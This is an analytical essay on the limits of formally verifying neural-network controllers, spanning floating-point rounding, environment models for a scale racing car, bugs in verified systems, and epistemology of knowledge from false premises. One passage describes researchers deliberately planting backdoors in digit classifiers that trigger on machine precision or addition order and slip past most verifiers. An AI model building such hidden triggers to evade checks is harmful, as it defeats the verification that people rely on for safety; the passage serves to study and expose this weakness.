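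Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, uses a short counterexample to refute the claim that no theorem can hold of a real program. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any program meets it, including one that runs on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. But such a specification requires nothing of the machine. If it required the machine to send a braking command, no single step of logic would show that the machine does so.

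Three years before Fetzer, Brian Cantwell Smith described the problem without relying on the difference between algorithms and programs. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) distinguishes the relation between a program and a model of the world from the relation between that model and the world itself. Programmers write both the program and the specification in the model's terms, so a proof shows only that two descriptions are compatible. Smith proposed calling this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He said that nobody had a theory of the relation between the model and the world.

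Smith's main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Nobody had proved the system correct, but he argues that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem, because the designers had not included the moon in their model. Simulation would not have helped either, since it would have used the same model.

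Barwise thought the gap was real but ordinary, since all applied mathematics has it. Its results are conditional. If the axioms are true, so are the theorems, and if a model fits its subject closely enough, theorems about the model correspond to facts. There is usually no mathematical proof that the condition holds, but people have good reasons to accept many models, because the predictions succeed or because they understand how the thing works. Computers are an especially favourable case because engineers build them to behave like their models. He did criticise verification researchers for sometimes failing to distinguish the model from the thing it represents, an error he called the Fallacy of Identification.

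Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes a similar reply. Newton proved theorems about a mathematical model of the planets, and people use them to predict eclipses. No one can prove that the planets will keep following the model, but every science has this problem when it draws conclusions about the future from the past. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

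Developers of verified software do not make that claim. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that his team tests seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) whose functions are all verified. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what the designers intended. Testing alone would not be enough, because a program may work on a million inputs and fail on the next. Paulson reports that researchers who tested CompCert, a largely verified C compiler, found errors only in its unverified parts. This suggests that the proofs carry over to real machines quite well.

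Fetzer was right that no theorem about a program can establish, on its own, what a physical machine will do. Verification can still be useful, and people may still be able to know how a verified machine will behave, because they can know the conditional and combine it with empirical premises: the memory holds the right numbers, the chip carries out its instructions as its manual describes, and the program computes the function in the theorem. Barwise wrote that applied mathematics may not guarantee knowledge of the physical world but can lead to "the next best thing", justified true belief. He may have conceded too much, since a method can give us knowledge without guaranteeing it. Engineers, for example, know many things about bridges that they have never proved.

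### Rounding and the order of addition

The last of those premises, that the program computes the function in the theorem, is usually false for a neural network. Most verifiers analyse the network as if it used exact real arithmetic, but the vehicle's computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and rounds to the nearest number it can store. After 1,000, the next numbers it can store are 1,010, 1,020 and so on. It has to add five 2s and 1,000, then subtract 1,000. The exact answer is 10.

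- **Small numbers first:** the five 2s make 10, adding 1,000 gives 1,010, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 10.
- **Large number first:** 1,000 + 2 is 1,002, which the computer rounds to 1,000. The same happens with each of the other 2s, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0.

Real computers do the same with larger numbers. In double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. The result also depends on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Each neuron computes a long sum, which the hardware may split among many processors. The order of addition then depends on the chip, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once, and it may vary between runs on the same machine.

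*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes between theoretical and practical soundness in verifiers. Let f(x) be a network's exact output for input x, and let r(x, M) be the set of outputs that machine M might produce for it, where M includes the hardware, number format and order of operations. The paper arranges the output so that the required property holds when every component is at least zero. A verifier is theoretically sound if it answers "safe" only when f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in the chosen range. It is practically sound if it answers "safe" only when z ≥ 0 for every such x that M can represent and every z in r(x, M).

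Verifiers use limited precision too, and carefully built ones account for their own rounding by keeping an interval for each result, with its lower end rounded down and its upper end rounded up. On the three-figure computer, a verifier that adds the small numbers first never has to round. Its interval, from 10 to 10, contains the exact answer but not the 0 that another machine might produce. A verifier that adds the large number first gets an interval from 0 to 50, which contains both. Both verifiers bound the exact sum correctly, but whether their intervals also contain the other machine's result depends on the order in which they happen to add.

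A verifier that used exact arithmetic would have the same problem, since it would compute 10 and miss the 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods cover the machine's output if they add the numbers in the order that makes that output smallest or largest. No simple rule finds that order. Starting with the largest numbers, for instance, does not always give the smallest result, and they suspect that finding the order is NP-hard in general.

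### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász and colleagues then showed how much the two networks can differ. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that sums fixed numbers much like those above. The sum depends on the precision or the order of addition that the machine uses. On some machines, the sum switches on a hidden part of the network, called a backdoor, which changes the answers.

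One version has a backdoor triggered by 32-bit arithmetic. It classifies 98.11% of test images correctly on a 64-bit machine and 0.11% on a 32-bit machine. Another version, Order1, responds to the order of addition. In the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, it classified 0.11% of images correctly when given one at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten. Batch size had the opposite effect in another library, Flux, on an ordinary processor. The weights and images were the same throughout.

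Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks and the first 100 test images. Each verifier had to prove that small changes to an image could not change the network's answer. The researchers counted a verifier as sound on a network only if it certified none of the images. All ten configurations passed on Order1. On Order2, whose backdoor is harder for verifiers to detect, four passed by luck and six failed. All ten failed on the precision network and on Order3, the hardest of the order-based networks. None of the eight machine settings the researchers tried activated the Order3 backdoor, but they argue that a verifier should allow for it because nobody can easily list every order a complex machine might use.

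β-CROWN is among the tools that failed, and it belongs to the same family of methods as several of the closed-loop tools in the previous section. The experiments involved image classifiers, not vehicles, but a closed-loop tool that bounds the exact network has the same gap.

All of these networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a sum that contains both 2⁵³ and 1. A standard bound in numerical analysis limits the rounding error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, to n − 1 times the rounding unit times the total of their absolute values. For 100 numbers no larger than 1, in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 0.0006. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, it is about 6, which is more than the exact answer of 2. A closed-loop proof with some margin can therefore account for ordinary rounding if the verifier carries the error through every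 layer and adds it to the range of possible commands. Without that step, we don't know whether the margin is large enough.

Small failures do occur without sabotage. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in their neurons. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof that relied on outputs never falling as inputs rise would be wrong about the program, though by less than one part in ten million.

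They also took 208 problems for which verifiers of exact networks had found counterexamples, translated the networks into C, and ran the counterexamples again. In two of the problems (about 1%), none of the counterexamples still worked, so the verdict had changed or at least lost its evidence. They had no comparable way to check the "safe" verdicts, which matter more for a guarantee.

### Verifying the program itself

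One remedy is to verify the program instead of the exact network. Tools for this already exist for ordinary software, and many can handle floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for numbers with fractions. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems. Each problem is a complete C program containing all or part of a neural network, paired with a property to check. The networks have up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

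On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but it also reported 121 errors that did not exist. False alarms waste time, but wrong "safe" verdicts are more dangerous because they certify unsafe programs. PeSCo returned 34 "safe" verdicts, and 10 of them were wrong. The 2024 version of ESBMC was correct on 162 problems and wrong on none.

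The tools did best on single layers, solving 42% of the problems on average, but they averaged below 10% on whole networks. The problems include 296 about control networks, which were trained to balance a pole on a cart, fly in formation or dock a spacecraft. CBMC returned 80 correct verdicts on these, and the other seven tools returned none. These problems concern only the network, so a closed-loop proof at this level would be harder still.

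Even a proof about a C program makes assumptions about other software. Many networks call standard mathematical functions such as tanh, and the C language leaves their exact results to whoever writes the library. In a separate experiment, Manino and colleagues gave the tools the full code of these functions. With one library, this removed almost all wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka. However, CPAChecker and PeSCo returned many more verdicts than before, most of them wrong. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly.

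Developers can instead make the vehicle's computer easier to reason about. If it always adds in the same known order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding is practically sound. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, also helps. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a sum becomes too large to store, and developers can bound the rounding elsewhere. They could also run the network on the aircraft's own computer at every point of the grid that Bak and Tran used for ACAS Xu. If the computer always gave the same output for the same input, this would produce a complete record of the commands the network can issue.

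Each of these methods adds an assumption about the machine to those about starting states, dynamics and observation. This assumption is needed only when the proof covers the program that runs, rather than just the network as a mathematical function. Developers are well placed to make it true, since they choose the chip and can forbid changes to the software. But they have to enforce it strictly, because a new library version, or a switch from single inputs to batches, can change the order in which numbers are added without changing any of the network's weights.

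## How environment models are built and how they fail

Developers cannot control a wet road or a glass door as they can a vehicle's computer, so they have to write down what they believe about the world outside the computer. These beliefs come from physics, measurements and expectations about how people will use the vehicle. Engineers also often leave something out of the model because the verifier cannot handle it.

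### Where the assumptions come from

Engineers usually choose the simplest equations of motion they can defend. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a network to fly a simulated four-rotor drone past two obstacles. Their model describes the drone by its position and velocity along three axes. The network sets the acceleration along each axis directly, with small corrections for drag and coupling between the axes. A real four-rotor drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, but the model doesn't include tilt. The simulation runs in steps of 0.4 seconds and covers eight seconds.

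These simplifications suited the goal of showing that including verification in training produces networks that a fast verifier can handle. Chaudhury and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Anyone relying on such a proof for a real drone would need separate evidence that omitting tilt from the model does not matter.

Engineers usually get the numbers in the equations by driving the vehicle, recording what it does, and choosing the values that make the equations best match the recordings. Values fitted on a clean floor with new tyres may be wrong for a dusty floor with worn tyres.

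Other road users are harder to measure. Seshia and colleagues describe one approach, which infers a driver's goals from recorded behaviour. The result depends on the amount and quality of the data, and on which features of the situation the designers thought to include. Seshia and colleagues based some of their own driver models on volunteers in driving simulators, who may take risks they would not take on a road.

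Finally, engineers bound the starting states and often the duration, partly to keep the computation manageable. Some methods remove the time limit. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a neural controller for a highway car avoids collisions with neighbouring cars for an unlimited time. But the model has to be right for the whole trip, and a longer trip gives more opportunities for something outside the model to happen.

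### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov and colleagues verified neural controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car and also used them to drive the real car. The car runs at constant throttle down a hallway and around a right-angled turn. The network steers it using only a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the walls in many directions.

They modelled the motion with a bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one. If x and y give the car's position, v its speed, θ its heading, δ the steering angle and u the throttle, the equations are

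ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = v tan δ / (l_f + l_r), v̇ = c_a (c_m (u − c_h) − v).

The constants fitted to the real car are c_a = 1.633, c_m = 0.2, c_h = 4 and l_f = l_r = 0.225 m, where l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear of the car. At the chosen throttle, u = 16, the speed settles at 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s.

The usual bicycle model also has a slip angle, β, between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Ivanov and colleagues set β to zero because its formula, β = arctan(l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r)), contains an arctangent, which most tools for this kind of verification do not support. They argue that β is usually small at low speed, and they saw no significant worsening of the model's predictions without it. But by their formula, β is about 7.6 degrees at the maximum steering angle of 15 degrees. The car may rarely steer that hard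 for half a second at top speed, but if it did, the two versions of the model would put it about 16 cm apart, which is more than half the clearance they set out to prove.

The scanner model uses only geometry. A ray's length is the perpendicular distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from the perpendicular. With a wall 1 m away, a ray at 60 degrees measures 2 m. At 75 degrees it measures 3.86 m and at 76 degrees 4.13 m, so an error of one degree in the car's heading can change a reading by 27 cm. A ray that meets nothing within 5 m is recorded as 5 m. The real scanner has 1,081 rays, but verification work grows exponentially with the number of rays, so most of the networks used 21.

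This model does not include reflections. When a shiny surface deflects a real scanner's ray, the network receives a reading that looks like a gap in the wall.

The car starts somewhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, long enough to take the turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway. The specification is that it never comes within 0.3 m of either wall. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks with 21 rays by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. They trained six with the DDPG algorithm and six with its more stable successor, TD3. Their tool verified ten of the twelve, and they stopped it on the other two after ten hours.

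### What happened on the real floor

They then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway unaltered. Each network made ten seven-second runs in each setting. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This requirement is weaker than the one in the proof, since a car that passed 10 cm from a wall would still count as safe.

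About 90% of the runs were safe when the surfaces were covered. With them uncovered, one verified network fell from nine safe runs out of ten to none, and another from nine to two. One of the two unverified networks had eight safe runs. The totals below sum the published results for individual networks.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (4) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
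| DDPG, not verified (2) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| TD3, verified (6) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| **All verified (10)** | **90 of 100** | **64 of 100** |

The verified networks therefore crashed into a wall in 46 of their 200 runs, which the theorem rules out for a car that behaves as modelled. Unless the verifier or the car's software was faulty, some part of the environment model must have been false in each of those runs. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to missing laser rays, including those in the covered hallway, where they could not completely eliminate reflections. The crashes do not refute the theorem, just as the wet road did not refute the theorem about braking.

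They conclude that the scanner model is fairly accurate when there are no reflections, and that verification is then strongly correlated with safe performance. The evidence for the model's accuracy is good. The safe runs support it, and so does a comparison with scans from a stationary car, in which more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 cm of the prediction. They think the larger errors probably came from mismeasuring the car's orientation, which is plausible because slanting rays are very sensitive to it.

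In the covered hallway, the unverified networks did at least as well as the verified ones, with 19 safe runs out of 20 compared with 90 out of 100. This isn't surprising, because all twelve networks learned to drive in the same model, and a network that a tool fails to verify may still be safe. The runs support a narrower claim than the one about correlation. They suggest that networks proved safe in the model are mostly safe in a hallway that resembles it, but they don't show that verified networks are safer than unverified ones.

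In the uncovered hallway, the verified networks were safe in 64% of runs and the unverified ones in 40%, but this difference may be due to the training algorithm and have little to do with verification. The advantage comes entirely from the TD3 networks, all of which were verified. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones were safe in 35% of runs and the unverified ones in 40%.

How easily a network could be verified may have been a better guide. The tool cut the starting range into pieces 5 mm wide and tried smaller ones if that failed. Ivanov and colleagues take needing smaller pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs. In the uncovered hallway, the seven networks verified with 5 mm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, and the three that needed 2 mm pieces were safe in 12 of 30. However, six of those seven are the TD3 networks, and the seventh is the DDPG network that was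 safe only twice, so we can't tell whether ease of verification or the training algorithm explains the difference.

Ten runs per network is also a small sample. A network that is safe in 70% of runs would still have at least nine safe runs out of ten about 15% of the time. All the runs used the same car in the same place.

Ivanov and colleagues had verified only seven of the twelve networks in their 2019 preprint, and had verified three more by publication in 2020. The reported results of those three networks' real runs stayed the same. On the preprint's figures, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 covered runs and 47 of 70 uncovered ones, and the unverified networks in 45 of 50 and 29 of 50. The published version also gives five safe uncovered runs for a TD3 network that had nine in the preprint. The five may be a mistake, because a later study of the same recordings gives 90% for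 that network. If nine is right, the verified networks were safe in 68 of 100 uncovered runs rather than 64, which doesn't affect the main finding.

### Learning the sensor's faults from data

After seeing the reflections, Ivanov and colleagues imitated them by simulating four of their verified networks again with five rays missing at random around the turn. The networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car in the uncovered hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10. Even this crude imitation ranked the networks in roughly the same order as the real runs. The team also tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays, but the available training algorithms failed.

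*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) went further by learning a model of the scanner from recordings made on the real car. The researchers trained six new controllers for the same turn and simulated each one 50,000 times with each of three scanner models. The first model gave the true distances with a little random noise. The second dropped five rays for the whole run. The third was the learned model, a generative adversarial network trained to produce scans resembling the recorded ones. They then gave each controller a risk score. A negative score means, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of runs keep the required distance from the walls. They treat a positive score as unsafe.

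All six controllers had negative scores with the first scanner model and positive scores with each of the other two. The ranking also changed. A developer who used the first model to choose the controller with the largest safety margin would have chosen the one that scored worst under the learned model. The controller that scored best under the learned model ranked fifth out of six under the first.

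This may be partly because the networks were trained in the first model. Developers commonly use the same model to train a network and to verify it, as Ivanov and colleagues did. The network then learns to rely on the model's errors, and the verifier cannot detect this because its model contains the same errors.

The researchers compared the steering commands that each controller gave in response to generated scans and to real ones. For all six controllers, scans from the learned scanner model led to commands closer to the real ones than scans from the other two models did, but one controller's commands were still distributed quite differently. The comparison covered only the first three seconds of each run, on the straight part of the hallway, because there was no record of the car's exact position.

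These scores came from sampled runs, so they were not a proof. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used recorded data in a closed-loop proof. It kept the geometric model of the scanner and added a second network that predicts, from the car's position and heading and the ideal scan, which rays will go missing. The model then sets those rays to the maximum distance. The second network makes a yes-or-no decision for each ray because reflections appear and disappear suddenly. A network with a continuous output would also produce intermediate readings, which never occur.

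They trained this noise network on 115 recorded runs of the real car, in several sizes, partly to find the largest that their verifier could handle. The largest network they trained predicted every ray correctly in all the scans, but the one they used in the proof did so in only 87% of them. Both figures are for the training data, because they had too few runs to keep any back for testing. They also simulated four of the original controllers with the 87% network. The simulated cars were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of runs, and the real ones in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0%. The simulations correctly showed which controller was worst but overestimated the safety of all four, though the differences for the first three are small given ten real runs each. The theorem doesn't cover any hazard that the noise network leaves out.

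Waite and colleagues then verified one controller together with a third network meant to restore the missing rays. They proved that the car takes the turn safely from anywhere in the 20 cm starting range. The verifier had to split the range into 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average. The proof assumes that the car starts at one exact heading, which a person placing it by hand can't achieve. Waite and colleagues left testing on the real car for future work.

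The old theorem applied only if there were no reflections, while the new one applies if reflections occur where the noise network predicts them. That assumption is much more realistic for the place where the recordings were made, but in another building, with metal in different places, it could be as wrong as the old one. Ivanov and others widened the model differently, by verifying a controller for any track made up of five kinds of segment, though they too used a simulation model of the car.

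### Faults at the edge of verified software

Verified software without any learning also fails at its boundary with the outside world. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Each had a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 were in the layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the file system.
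- 3 were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.
- 2 were in specifications.

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Many of the known bugs they reviewed in similar unverified systems were in the protocols. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

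Many of the remaining bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. The developers of one system, Verdi, had assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece. When a request arrived in parts, the server tried to read the first part as a complete request and crashed. Another system, Chapar, implemented an algorithm designed for a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A single lost message could keep a server's users from ever seeing an update.

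These were three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. But the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools where the bugs occurred usually total only a few hundred lines, so developers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers of a neural controller have a harder task. A programmer can look up whether a network protocol may lose messages and then write code to resend them. No comparable documentation exists for a hallway, and the team found missing laser rays difficult to handle even after learning about them.

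### Three ways for a model to be wrong

An environment model may have a wrong parameter, omit a phenomenon, or have become wrong since the engineers built it. These failures call for different evidence.

A wrong parameter is usually the easiest error to deal with, because the engineers know which quantity to measure again. Suppose the racing car's constant c_m is really 0.22 instead of 0.2. Its top speed is then 2.64 m/s, and it travels about 26 cm between steering commands instead of 24. The network gets a new reading of the walls ten times a second, so it can partly correct for the car being further along than the model predicts. If the real car always stays within a distance Δ of its modelled position, a modelled clearance of r guarantees a real clearance of at least r − Δ. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* has a theorem of this kind for risk scores.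 A small error can still cause a crash when there is no margin, as in the braking example, where the car needs the full 6.67 m/s².

A missing phenomenon is harder to find. The racing car's equations contain no constant that could make a wall disappear from the scanner's view, so measuring every constant more precisely would not have revealed the problem. The early-warning station that mistook the moon for missiles failed in the same way, as did Chapar with its lost messages. Margins do not help much either, because the real system may soon be far from where the model puts it. In the risk-score experiments, the car started from the same positions under the dropped-ray model and the learned one, and the largest differences between paired runs were more than fifteen times the risk scores they were meant to correct. The resulting bounds were valid but much too loose to show that any controller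 was safe.

People usually find out that a model omits a phenomenon when they run the real system, or because they have seen the phenomenon elsewhere. Someone who had used laser scanners indoors might have predicted the reflections before the first run. Once modelers know about a phenomenon, they can often represent it as a parameter, such as the number of missing rays, and then measure it or allow for a range of values.

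An environment model can fail because the environment changed after the model was built, even if the original evidence was excellent. Suppose a developer had verified the DDPG network that failed every uncovered run, tested it in the covered hallway, and seen nine safe runs out of ten. If someone then took the covers down, the network would hit a wall every time, or nearly every time. The developer's measurements would still be correct for the day they were made, but they would no longer describe the hallway the car was driving in.

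A change may alter a parameter, as when tyres wear down, or introduce a new phenomenon, as when someone installs a glass door. Testing before the vehicle goes into service can reveal parameters that are already wrong and existing phenomena that the model leaves out. It cannot rule out later changes to the tyres or the hallway, so the developer has to control those changes or check for them while the vehicle is in use.

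## Reasoning from assumptions that are believed but not known

An engineer can have good reasons for every assumption in an environment model without knowing that every one is true. She can still deduce from the model that the car will stop, but philosophers disagree about whether she can come to know this by deducing it.

### Knowledge from knowledge

Aristotle begins *Posterior Analytics* by observing that anyone who teaches or learns by argument draws on knowledge they already have. He reserves the name "demonstration" for a deduction that produces scientific knowledge. He requires its premises to be true, primary (needing no demonstration of their own), immediate, better known than the conclusion, prior to it, and related to it as cause to effect. He points out that a person may reason from true premises without demonstrating anything.

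An environment model meets few of these conditions. Someone has to measure a road's grip, and the grip could have been different. The model may not even be better known than the conclusion, because a person who has watched the car stop a hundred times may be surer that it will stop than of how fast it decelerates. A theorem about the model comes much closer to what Aristotle had in mind than a claim about the car does.

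*Conditions of a Strictly Scientific Conclusion*, a textbook commentary on this passage, says that a true conclusion may sometimes follow from false premises, but that falsity as such is never the origin of a truth. Modern philosophers have mostly dropped the demands about causes and primary premises, but they still argue about whether the premises must be true and whether the person must know them.

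### Closure and its converse

Closure is the principle that deduction extends knowledge. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* prefers, someone who knows p and comes to believe q by correctly deducing it from p also knows q. A two-premise version fits the certifier, who reasons from both the conditional guarantee and the claim that the environment matches the model.

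Closure applies only to people who know their premises. A certifier may know the conditional guarantee but merely believe that the environment is as modelled. In that case, we can't use closure to determine whether he knows the car will stop.

Closure can even give the certifier a reason to doubt that he knows the car will stop before the obstacle. A pensioner seems to know that he will not be able to afford a mansion on the French Riviera this year. This entails that he will not win the lottery, yet few people would say that he knows he will not win. Similarly, if the car will stop before the obstacle, then nobody has just spilled enough diesel on the road to make it slide into the obstacle. If the certifier knows that the car will stop, he can come to know by a short deduction that there is no such spill, but he may hesitate to claim that he knows this.

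To conclude that he does *not* know the car will stop, we need a principle that takes us from knowing a conclusion to knowing its premises. Federico Luzzi named it in *Counter-Closure* (2010), and Ball and Blome-Tillmann state it in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*: if a person knows q, and believes q solely on the basis of a competent deduction from premises that include p, then the person knows p. Because of the word "solely", the principle does not apply if his belief also rests on other evidence, such as test drives.

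Every environment model contains some false assumptions, such as that the brakes respond without delay, and nobody can know a falsehood. So if counter-closure is true, and people deduce their conclusions from these assumptions with no other grounds for them, then no one has ever come to know by verification that a vehicle is safe.

### The miscounted audience

Ted Warfield challenged the principle in 2005 with two examples, which Ball and Blome-Tillmann reprint. In one, a speaker counts his audience, gets 53, and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. There are really 52 people, because someone changed seats and he counted that person twice. In the other, a man reads 2:58 pm on his expensive watch, when it is really 2:56, and concludes that he is not late for a 7 pm meeting. Both premises are false, but it would be odd to deny that the speaker knows he has enough handouts. Warfield inferred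 that a false premise can yield knowledge.

Peter Klein agreed in 2008 and tried to define when a falsehood is useful in this way. As Ball and Blome-Tillmann report his definition, the person must be justified in the false belief and must need it to reach the conclusion. The false belief must also entail a truth that supports the conclusion, and the evidence for the false belief must justify that truth. For example, "there are 53 people here" entails "there are fewer than 60". *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, an essay on Klein's work, summarises the idea as reasoning that is close enough to a line of reasoning containing only truths. It adds that Klein still seems to regard the reliance on a falsehood as a defect, though not a fatal one.

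Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that the speaker's conclusion rests on a tacit belief, not on the falsehood. On their account, he forms an explicit belief from his count that there are exactly 53 people and a tacit belief that there are about 53. The tacit belief is true, and he knows it. To test this, they suppose that someone who has counted the room fifteen times tells him the number is certainly not 53. He would not start to worry about his handouts, though he should if his confidence rested on that exact number.

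They contrast this with a man who really does depend on a falsehood. Bill, from Pittsburgh, wants to know whether to take a winter coat to Toronto, where the average low in March is −5 °C. He misremembers how to convert this to Fahrenheit, and with his formula he would have got 49 degrees and left the coat at home. But he also makes several typing errors on his calculator, gets 18 degrees, and packs the coat. He is right to pack it, but only because his errors cancel out, and he does not know that he will need it. (Ball and Blome-Tillmann's own conversion is wrong too, since it gives 15 °F and the correct figure is 23, but their point survives.)

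They also derive counter-closure from a general theory that only knowledge can justify a belief. If that theory is right and the speaker's conclusion is justified solely by a premise, he must know that premise. Anyone who finds Warfield's examples convincing will probably reject the theory, so the derivation mainly shows how counter-closure fits with other views.

In *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, Montminy (2014) asks what supports the belief in the nearby truth. He imagines the man with the watch waking from a nap indoors, with no other clue to the time. A reliable source has told the man that his watch is exactly right. Suppose he is also justified in believing that the watch is nearly right if it is not exactly right. Then he can learn that it is not 2:58 and still reasonably think it is about 3 pm, and Montminy grants that the man knows he is not late.

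Without that further belief, learning that it is not 2:58 would leave him with no idea how wrong the watch is. The fact that it is not 2:58 is then a defeater, and on Montminy's view the man does not know that he is not late. Klein accepts that the man's actual reasoning has a defeater, but thinks it is enough that another line of reasoning leads from the same evidence to the approximate time, and from there to the conclusion. Montminy answers that this other reasoning has the same defeater. This seems right, because evidence that supports "about 3 pm" only if the watch is perfectly accurate gives no support once the watch turns out not to be.

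Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, doubt that people always have the tacit beliefs that Ball and Blome-Tillmann attribute to them, or that they rely on these beliefs when they have them. In their own account, the speaker knows that his count came to 53 and that his counts of such audiences are off by at most five or so. From these two premises about the method of measurement, he can infer that there are fewer than 100 people, and he needs no belief about their exact or approximate number to do so.

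### True premises that nobody knows

Luzzi argues against counter-closure with cases in which the premise is true but not known. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma*, a recent reply to him, quotes his main example. Ingrid hears the television, which she did not turn on, and infers that her flatmate Humphrey is in the lounge. From this she deduces that he is in the house. Humphrey is in the lounge, but only by chance. He leaves the room whenever football is on, the World Cup has filled every channel, and Ingrid happens to be listening during the one minute of the day without it. So she does not know that he is in the lounge. But Humphrey is agoraphobic and would leave the house only in an emergency that Ingrid would notice, so her belief that he is in the house could not easily have been false. Luzzi thinks that she knows he is in the house.

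If so, a person can gain knowledge by deduction from a premise that is true but not known. Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Unknown Truth*, nevertheless denies that knowledge can depend essentially on a falsehood. Branden Fitelson disagrees, and had devised a stronger version of the watch case. A man usually checks the time on a clock tower, and doesn't know that it has stopped at 2:56. At 2:56 a passing truck hides the tower. A minute later he looks at his watch instead, which runs a minute slow and also shows 2:56. His belief about the time is false, but on Warfield's view he knows that he is not late for his 7 pm meeting. If he had seen the tower at 2:56, his belief about the time would have been true, but Fitelson thinks he would not have known that he was not late, because the clock had stopped. So his knowledge depends on the premise being false.

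Luzzi replies that the man would have known he was not late in either case, because with four hours to spare he could not easily have been wrong. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* defends Fitelson by testing instead whether the person's reasons would survive learning more of the truth. If the man learned that the clock had stopped, he would lose his reason for thinking he was not late. Further facts, such as that it stopped some multiple of twelve hours ago and that it is not night, would give him a new reason without restoring the old one. By the same test, Ingrid does not know that Humphrey is in the house.

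Each of these positions has a drawback. Warfield and Klein must reject counter-closure, and so lose the simplest explanation of Gettier's original cases, which is that the person reasoned from something false. Hofmann and Kohl point out that Warfield and Klein must then explain why some false premises yield knowledge and others don't. Closeness to the truth is not enough. If the man's watch had stopped at 2:58 the day before, his belief would have been just as close to the truth, but he would have lacked knowledge, like Russell's man with the stopped clock.

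Ball and Blome-Tillmann can keep the principle only if people have and use many beliefs they never state. The published version of *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood* argues that we cannot sensibly suppose a person lacks these beliefs, because someone who believed that there were exactly 53 people but not that there were about 53 would be very strange. Montminy has to separate what produced a belief from what makes it knowledge, and he allows that the result may not count as inferential knowledge in a strict sense. Hofmann and Kohl must say that people who have no idea how accurately they count do not learn from counting that 100 handouts are enough. Luzzi must accept that someone can know from a stopped clock that they are not late, and his critic must deny that Ingrid knows where Humphrey is.

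### Three cars that stop

The following cases apply these views to an engineer working on the braking car. The network commands full braking 30 m from the obstacle, the permitted speed is still 20 m/s, and the theorem applies only if the deceleration b is at least 6.67 m/s². In each case, the engineer deduces that the car will stop, and it does.

**An inexact reading.** Her test rig shows 8 m/s², and she believes that b is exactly 8. The true value is 7.5, so the car stops in 26.7 m. Her records show that the rig is never wrong by more than 1 m/s², so her evidence also supports the claim that b is at least 7.

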